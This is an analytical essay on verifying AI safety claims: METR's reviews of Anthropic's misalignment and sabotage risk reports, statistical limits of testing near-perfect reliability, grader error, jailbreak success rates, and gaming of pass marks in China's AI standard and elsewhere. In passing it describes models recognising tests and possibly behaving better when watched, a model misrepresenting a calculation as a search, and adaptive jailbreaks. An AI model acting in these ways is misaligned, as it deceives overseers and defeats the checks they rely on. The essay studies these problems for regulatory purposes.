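The old policy didn't define "acceptable levels" by a probability, so Anthropic's staff had to judge whether a model met them, just as they judge the risk now. Version 3.0 changed what happens when their judgement is unfavourable. People can therefore prefer judgement to numbers and still think the new policy is worse, because a safety case is much more useful when the developer has to stop something if the case fails.

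### METR's reviews

METR has now reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, so they are a good test of whether outside judgement adds anything. The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published reviews by its own staff and by METR alongside it. For the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both the version of 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

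In May, METR (2026) examined a different claim, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this claim partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

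METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields. A regulator who looked only at the final verdict would have missed that Anthropic's argument had failed.

The October review of the misalignment section was similar but more worrying. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one. The safeguards and the alignment training would not have persuaded them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident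 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A model's limited ability is a poor basis for a safety case because AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. The argument gets weaker with each release and may fail at a point nobody notices. The reviewers' doubt about the methods makes this worse, since the same reassuring report could appear before and after that point. If a model's safety depends on safeguards instead, the company can try to strengthen them before it releases the next model.

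METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows how hard that point could be to spot. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is much less useful if people are still debating months later whether it should have gone off. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so both the threshold and the models were changing.

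Outside reviewers can see and publish only what a company allows. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. After reading examples left out of the public version of the report, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

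METR got much more access for its November work but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, because a safety review that taught competitors how to build more powerful models could increase the danger. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions, and it described the important redactions as far as it could. But it also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't examine that evidence to choose between them.

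Cotra answers that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. They could spot an evaluator that was too friendly to its client, and rival companies could copy precautions that worked. Cotra works for METR, an evaluator, and so has an interest in more outside investigations, but her proposal would also expose METR's mistakes. The November redactions show that current practice is still far from what she wants.

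### Do frameworks without numbers have weak teeth?

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index makes the main objection to all this. Its panel of seven experts assessed nine companies, and the best grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B-minus. OpenAI got a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C. The index describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because they lack quantitative thresholds.

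Words are certainly an imprecise way to describe risk. People could call a yearly risk of 1% "low", but they could also use that word for a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times smaller. When Anthropic changed its description of the risk from "very low" to "low", nobody outside the company could tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Defenders of judgement can reply that a number would have told outsiders little more. If Anthropic had written "0.01% a year", it would have based that figure on the same survey, the same tests and the same methods that METR doubted, and would have sounded more certain. Even Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, don't want such estimates to settle decisions.

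Breaching a threshold also needs to have consequences. The index's reviewers criticised xAI because no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". More precise thresholds wouldn't fix this, nor would they fix the problem at OpenAI, where the people who want to launch a product can overrule the people who assess its dangers.

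Companies have sometimes held back without a numerical limit. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Those decisions are only weak evidence for relying on judgement, because the companies chose when and how much to slow down, and acted after things had gone wrong. The index harshly criticises the companies' broader statements in favour of a possible pause. Each makes a pause conditional on several rivals in several countries stopping at once, and none defines what would start or end it or who would decide.

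The objection is therefore a weak argument for a yearly probability of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well enough to enforce, but a much better one for other measurable commitments. For example, a company could state how often its monitoring must catch a planted act of sabotage. The EU's code already asks for measurable tiers. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and OpenAI could make that promise now without estimating the chance of a disaster.

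None of these measures would let anyone outside the company reject its case. METR can call a report inadequate, but it can't block a model's release. American nuclear regulators also refuse to judge whether a reactor is safe enough by a single number alone, but the owner can't start the reactor without a licence from them.

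## Whether near-certainty can be verified

A regulator with the power to refuse a licence would still have to find out whether a system meets its target. A few hundred test questions are usually enough to check a target of 95%. Stricter targets need more tests, and even a regulator that could run them all would face errors that extra tests don't reduce.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester picks n harmful requests at random from a large collection, and the model refuses every one. The model may never fail, or the tester may have been lucky. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such luck would have had only a 5% chance:

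(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
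| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 |

A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so one bad answer in 3,000 supports a claim that the rate is below 0.16%, instead of the 0.1% supported by no failures. Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than showing that it is below some level. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes 10 million samples.

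A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 requests without a mistake. If its developer runs 20 such tests and submits only the best result, the chance of having a clean result to submit is about 63%. A regulator therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran, including any it didn't report.

The bound also applies only to the collection the tester sampled from. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's auto mode, for example, would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.4%, but they are no evidence about the different kind of attack Johann Rehberger used.

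### One failure in a billion hours

The rule applies to time as well as requests. To support aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a tester would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a single aircraft about 342,000 years. Supporting Stuart Russell's limit on the risk of extinction, 1 in 100 million per year, would take 300 million years without extinction.

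In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer that is allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If a computer just met that target, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be about 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

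Programmers usually fix each fault that a test reveals, so the two NASA researchers asked whether the trend in reliability could replace the missing tests. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

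Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The ones that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, increasing the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

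They also calculated what a perfect test result is worth to someone with no previous opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion.

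A stronger claim needs evidence from somewhere else, such as the developer's record. By a similar calculation, if n products made by the same method have all met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last ten models were all safe enough, this is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this is generous, because it assumes the new model resembles the old ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic used its experience with earlier models to support only the word "unlikely", which seems about right.

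Multiplying the failure rates of backup systems gives a tiny combined failure rate, but that figure is correct only if the systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

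Both papers conclude that testing can't establish such extreme reliability for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini add that even if engineers achieved it, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time. *IEC 61508*, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

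AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. At one cent each, three billion test requests would cost $30 million, which a leading developer could afford. If none of them failed, that would bound the failure rate at one in a billion requests, although a service that answers billions of requests a day could still fail daily at that rate. The bound would hold only if the test requests resembled real ones, the model stayed the same, attackers didn't learn new methods, and someone could grade three billion answers correctly.

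### Test requests and real ones

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the chance of a failure, the rate of a specified event and the expected severity as separate quantities. All three depend on what people ask. A model that gets one medical question in 50 wrong and makes no other mistakes is 98% reliable for a nurse who asks only medical questions and 100% reliable for a programmer who asks none.

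Safety tests deliberately contain unusual requests, because a random sample of ordinary chats would include few dangerous ones. This makes them good for finding weaknesses but bad for estimating how often a model will misbehave in use. Models can also distinguish tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts from several kinds of standard test and asked it to classify each as a test or a real conversation. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of each kind of test and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a larger test will measure its test behaviour more precisely but will not correct for the difference from its behaviour in use.

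To keep models from recognising tests, OpenAI replays real conversations. It takes recent chats from users who allow this, removes identifying information, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. An AI grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these replays as tests, so the method largely solves the problem for ordinary chats.

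After each release, OpenAI can compare its forecasts with what happened. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the typical forecast across several models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

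Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more useful where behaviour had changed noticeably, beating that assumption in eight of 11 such categories. Regulators would most want to know about those cases, so the method is valuable, but a 21-fold error would exceed the tenfold difference in failure rates between 99.9% and 99% safety.

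The larger problem for near-certain targets is that OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. OpenAI also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Past chats also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

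Outsiders have less data to work with than developers do. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for old chats. It would let an auditor notice a large discrepancy in a developer's figures, but not confirm a small failure rate.

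Even a correct measurement can go out of date while the same model is in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during those periods. A test on the day of release is therefore a poor guarantee of how the model will behave over the following six months.

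### Attackers who learn

Several defences with reported attack success rates near zero later failed when testers designed attacks to beat them. The original tests could have been large, honest and correctly graded, because the defences did stop the attacks their developers had tried.

In the rule of three, p is the chance that an attack picked at random from some fixed collection succeeds. An attacker who sees what gets blocked and changes tactics isn't picking from that collection any more. More attempts from the old collection narrow the bound on the old p and reveal little about the new one. A tester can hire skilled people and let them adapt too, but then each attempt depends on the ones before it, so 3,000 failed attempts by one team don't count as 3,000 independent trials. They are closer to one trial of one team. If ten teams of similar skill all fail, the rule of three says only that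 up to about 26% of such teams might succeed. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n.)

### When the grader is wrong

Nobody can read millions of answers, so testers rely on AI graders. Suppose a grader marks five of a model's 1,000 answers as harmful, for a safety score of 99.5%, but may have mislabelled up to ten answers (1%). If it missed ten harmful answers, the model gave 15 and its true score is 98.5%. If all five answers it marked were harmless, the true score could be 100%. Testers can't tell from the measured score where in this range the true score falls, and having the same grader mark a million more answers wouldn't help.

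Chouldechova and colleagues give a general formula. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, T the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and F the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average, the measured share is

T × α + F × (1 − α)

For very safe models, the measured failure rate depends almost entirely on the grader's false alarm rate, F. If a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a perfect model appears to fail 1% of the time, and a model that really fails once in 1,000 appears to fail 1.09% of the time. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to know F to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The graders in FAR.AI's study of jailbreak prices wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks, so even a flawless model would have appeared to fail at about that rate.

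People can remove false alarms by reading the answers the grader flagged, perhaps 1,000 out of 100,000. Harmful answers that the grader missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 99,000. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those are harmful would mean reading about 30,000 of them without finding one. The readers would also have to agree on what counts as harmful, and they could make mistakes as they got tired.

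Grader errors can also make one model look safer than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But because the grader makes different kinds of mistake with each model, the measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. In actual tests of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, researchers found that their graders often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful answer, and rarely did so with other models.

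### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare jailbreak studies to drug trials. Comparing one jailbreak method's results after 392 tries with another's after a single try is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

The team took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best method had scored 88%, and many others less than 60%. The graders differed, so the small gap between 83% and 88% means little, but simple repetition clearly explains much of the methods' apparent success.

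Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model could score badly on this test by giving helpful answers to harmless requests. The original study described it as concerning that attacks on political topics succeeded over 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests, they found that answering one would clearly break the company's rules, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't.

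Two models' attack success rates can be compared if both rates measure the same thing accurately. Testers should give both models the same harmful requests and the same number of tries, and should check the grader's errors separately for each model. Studies often leave out the details a reader needs to check this. A law that set one maximum attack success rate for all developers, without fixing the requests, number of tries and grader, would therefore set a different limit for each developer.

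### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a test produces no failures, near misses may still be informative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that uses them. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a request 999 times and answer it once. The researchers estimate the chance that the model will answer each test request, even if they have never seen it do so, and then look at the requests with the highest chances.

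Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, or 10^−4, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance, or 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it will shrink by a quarter again each time the number of requests grows tenfold, first to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The riskiest request in 10,000 should therefore have about a 0.6% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 2% chance. In general, if Q(n) is the chance that only one request in n exceeds, the method assumes that

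log(1/Q(n)) = c / n^k

and estimates c and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with results from the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the chance of harmful output from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. In most experiments they measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than asking a question thousands of times but misses other harmful answers.

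A forecast within a factor of ten is impressive for an event nobody has seen, and would help a developer decide where to look for trouble. It is much too rough for deciding whether a model meets a safety target, since with a forecast of 0.1% the true rate could be 0.01% or 1%. The method also relies on only ten requests, so an unusual sample can skew the forecast. The largest deployments in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models answer billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test and that attackers wouldn't adapt.

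In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, and tried to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the results for 2,050 others and came out about 60 times too low. Such errors can happen when a rare kind of prompt is especially dangerous and the test contains none, because near misses on ordinary prompts don't reveal that danger.

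Their remedy is to train the model so that its rare failures follow the pattern the forecasting method relies on, while blocking changes that would make the forecast more accurate by making the model riskier. This cut the average squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated world with hidden traps. The idea is attractive because engineers in other fields also choose designs that are easy to inspect. But a regulator should then test the model with requests the developer hasn't seen, because the training rewards the model for appearing predictable on familiar ones.

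Other researchers need fewer tests because they test more heavily where failures are common, then correct for the imbalance. If a tester picks one kind of question 100 times as often as users ask it, each failure on that kind of question counts as a hundredth of a failure. Kim and colleagues used this method, called importance sampling, on school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of one model's mistakes came when a particular fraction was 2/7. By concentrating on such weak spots, the team needed up to 156 times fewer tests for the same precision. They also found that failure rates could differ by a factor of 2.4 among models with more than 99.9% accuracy. The method suits mathematics because a computer can list every version of a problem and check every answer, but nobody can list every way to ask for help with a weapon.

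*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle to answers. The researchers make an unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers, and calculate how likely the original model was to give them. This method estimates the risk from a given request, but somebody still has to know which requests people will send.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, three steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance lead to an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. A tester can estimate each step with far fewer tests than the whole event would need. The researchers needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But they generated the prompts artificially and warn against treating the results as estimates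 of what happens in real use.

These methods make testing much cheaper, and they can help a developer find and fix rare faults. They help less with predicting what people will ask or whether an attacker will think of something new, which a tester still has to know even when testing takes 156 times fewer requests.

### What a regulator can check

A regulator can check an upper limit on the failure rate for a stated set of tests. For example, an independent laboratory could draw 3,000 requests at random from a secret collection, try each once, have people check the grader, and report that the failure rate on that collection is below 0.1%. The laboratory would need to replace the requests regularly, or developers would learn to pass that test. Another laboratory could repeat the work and catch a mistake, but no one can check an estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe this way.

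Even a modest bound is hard to prove when it applies to attackers rather than requests. The hypothetical limit of 10 deaths a year required safeguards that stop 7,999 out of 8,000 biological attackers. To verify this by the rule of three, 24,000 realistic attackers would have to try independently and all fail. No laboratory can recruit that many, but a laboratory can report how many hours or dollars a specified kind of attacker needs to develop a universal jailbreak, and check whether that amount falls from one model to the next.

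Time to repair is easier to measure because each failure adds data. A regulator can require a developer to record when it learned of a jailbreak, when it released a fix and whether the fix survived new variations of the attack. Fifty reports are enough to estimate the typical delay, and the regulator can check the developer's records by submitting a few test reports. Quick repairs limit the damage from weaknesses that attackers exploit many times, but they come too late if the first successful attack causes a catastrophe.

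For those cases, Littlewood and Strigini point to British nuclear guidance of the time, which told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it had to act, however good it seemed. If a plant needed to be safer than that, the extra protection had to come from separate safety systems. An AI regulator could likewise credit a model's safeguards only with the reliability that tests can support, and seek the remaining protection outside the model, for example in checks on who can buy dangerous materials.

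## What developers do when the pass mark is close to 100%

If a regulator credits a model only with the reliability that tests can support, the developer has a strong reason to do well on those tests, including in ways that raise the score without making the model safer. The popular form of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It restates a 1975 argument by the British economist Charles Goodhart that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy.

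A pass mark near 100% strengthens the temptation to dispute failures instead of fixing them, because the remaining failures are few and hard to fix. Suppose a model fails 15 of 1,000 test questions and the pass mark is 99%, so the developer must eliminate five failures. It can find out why the model gave those answers and retrain it, which may take weeks and break something else, or it can argue that five of the questions weren't harmful. If the pass mark were 70% and the model failed 400 questions, the developer would have to eliminate 100 failures, and arguing about five of them would make little difference.

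### China's 95% test

The Standardization Administration of China's standard for generative AI contains two pass marks. Its main text requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing intellectual property. An assessor checks this on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. The refusal test, in which a model should refuse at least 95% of 300 forbidden questions and at most 5% of 300 permitted ones, is in an annex that the drafters marked "for reference". Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* describes a single exam with 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate, which seems to merge the two tests.

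A sample of 300 is small enough for luck to matter. If a model answers a share q of all forbidden questions, the chance that it answers at most 15 of the 300 in the sample is

Σ (i = 0 to 15) C(300, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(300 − i)

where C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 300.

| True refusal rate | Expected failures in 300 questions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21 | About 10% |
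| 95% | 15 | About 57% |
| 97% | 9 | About 98% |

A company whose model exactly meets the standard therefore fails the forbidden-question half of the test more than four times in ten. If the model also refuses exactly 5% of the permitted questions, it passes both halves only about a third of the time. To be confident of passing, a company has to aim for a model that refuses about 97% of the forbidden questions and 3% of the permitted ones. A careful developer thus works to a stricter standard than the written one, which would be good for safety if the developer met it by improving the model.

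The standard also leaves providers an easier way to reach the pass mark, because they could train the model on the test questions. Providers build the question banks themselves as they prepare for an assessment. One of the standard's suggestions for making a model safer is to collect questions that can draw out risky answers, use them to "optimize the model", and then test again. That is sensible engineering, but the clauses on the banks don't tell providers to keep some questions out of training.

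Suppose a model refuses 80% of forbidden questions it has never seen. Its developer trains it on the minimum bank of 500 questions until it refuses 99% of those, but the training doesn't improve how it handles other questions. The model should now fail about three questions in a sample of 300 and pass easily. The standard requires providers to update the banks at least once a month but doesn't specify how many questions must change. The model would still pass more often than not until about a fifth of the questions were new. This is an extreme case, because real training usually carries over to other questions to some extent.

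A provider can also choose which subjects to cover heavily. The forbidden bank needs at least 20 questions on each of 17 subjects, including separatism, terrorism and ethnic hatred. That accounts for 340 of the 500 questions, and the provider can spread the other 160 as it likes. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions about terrorism and refuses the other 480. On average, about 12 of the 20 will appear in a sample of 300, and the model is allowed 15 failures, so it passes about 95% of the time. The pass mark gives every question the same weight, so an insult about somebody's home region counts as much as propaganda for a terrorist group.

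The standard expects providers to use classification models both to filter the training data and to assess the finished model's answers. If the same classifier does both jobs, it will probably miss in the answers whatever it missed in the data. To guard against this, the standard requires people to check at least 1,000 answers by hand. It also guards against models passing by refusing everything sensitive, because the bank of permitted questions must include at least 20 on each of several sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, its history and its ethnic groups.

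### Preparing for the exam

Chinese officials can test models themselves instead of relying on a provider's own questions. Euronews (2024) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was testing models from start-ups and from large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times article in which an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a team from the regulator ran the audit in the company's conference room. The process took months, and the company failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. It asked other companies for advice and passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

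By December 2025, AI companies could pay specialised agencies to help them pass the test that chatbots must pass before they go public. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports on these agencies and describes the test as ideological. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* compares the agencies to test-preparation services and calls them a "cottage industry".

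This kind of preparation can be legitimate. Driving schools teach people to pass a test, and most students can drive afterwards because the test involves driving on real roads. Similarly, coaching makes a chatbot safer to the extent that the exam questions resemble what its users ask. No published study has measured how closely the Chinese exam's questions do. The existence of the agencies does show that companies are willing to pay for help passing it.

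The incentive is strong if a company can't launch without passing, but scholars have disagreed about whether companies must pass before launching. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who noted that many companies only had to register their security assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who thought regulators were treating registration more like a licence. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert. That total doesn't show how many services failed, or how many attempts the successful ones needed.

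Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* relays reports that some companies blocked everything about Xi, with Moonshot's Kimi as the main example. Others trained their models to give approved answers, which also satisfies a limit on refusals. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot its top rating on questions about socialist values that were chosen to be difficult. The chatbot's "safety compliance rate" was 66.4%, far below 95%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 7.1%.

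The most careful evidence about Chinese models comes from Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that it had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other five models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

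False answers aren't refusals, so they wouldn't count against a company that must keep its refusals under 5%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots also avoided refusing when asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule, by repeating the government's own wording.

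Pan and Xu don't claim that regulation caused any of this. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against weaker technology as the explanation. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed each model's refusal rate by much less than the overall gap between Chinese and other models, so biases in Chinese-language training data are unlikely to be the whole explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before China's first rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, but it was also developed at a university, which may explain the difference. All four models are older than the November 2025 standard, so the study can't measure the effect of the 95% pass mark, but it could serve as a baseline for a later study.

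Woo's article suggests that Chinese developers put more effort into some kinds of safety than others. Researchers outside China told him that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Sheehan said that recent tests had found the Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak in English. American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers found that much of the censorship disappeared, so companies had probably added it outside the model rather than building it in. The new standard partly addresses this, because its 90% test applies to the model's output before any filter changes it.

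### Choosing the denominator

A company can also improve a percentage by choosing what to divide by. Facebook's reported "proactive rate" for hate speech rose from about 24% at the end of 2017 to 97% at the end of 2020. This rate is the share of the posts Facebook acted on that it had found before any user reported them. It leaves out posts that nobody found, so it doesn't show that Facebook caught 97% of the hate speech on its site, as many readers thought.

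In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One team had estimated that year that the company's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. A company can remove this little and still have a high proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them. Suppose users post 2,000 hateful messages and the company removes 100, of which it found 97 itself. Its proactive rate is 97%, but it has removed only 5% of the hate speech. If it then removes another 100 that users report, it has removed twice as much, but its proactive rate falls to 48.5%.

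Anyone trying to raise the proactive rate would therefore want fewer reports from users. According to the Journal, Facebook had cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made the automated systems look more successful than they were. The documents describe these changes as a way to save money, so the better score may have been a side effect.

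Facebook replied that it also limits how many people see a suspect post, which a count of removals leaves out. It preferred to measure prevalence, the share of all views that were views of hate speech, and put it at about 0.05% in mid-2021, roughly half the level of nine months earlier. Prevalence is a better measure because Facebook estimates it by having people label a sample of what users see, so undetected posts count against the company. But 99.95% of views could be free of hate speech mainly because most people post about harmless subjects.

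When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports much higher refusal rates on harder tests run by outsiders. The model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a testing company, and about 35% of the long practical tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Both sets of results can be correct. If 3% of sessions concern biology or security and the safeguards stop all of them, they trigger in only 3% of sessions overall. The company's average can therefore be accurate but useless to a microbiologist.

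### Changing what counts

English hospitals are the best-documented case of strict targets in a public service. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated each hospital and ambulance trust from zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met a few key targets. It published the ratings, and managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the system in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), using official audits and inspections.

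Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some trusts, the recorded times formed a smooth curve, with slightly fewer calls at each later minute. In others, there was a spike of arrivals just before eight minutes and a gap just after. Faster driving can't produce that pattern, and inspectors concluded that about a third of trusts had "corrected" their times. Some trusts also classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, so their results weren't comparable.

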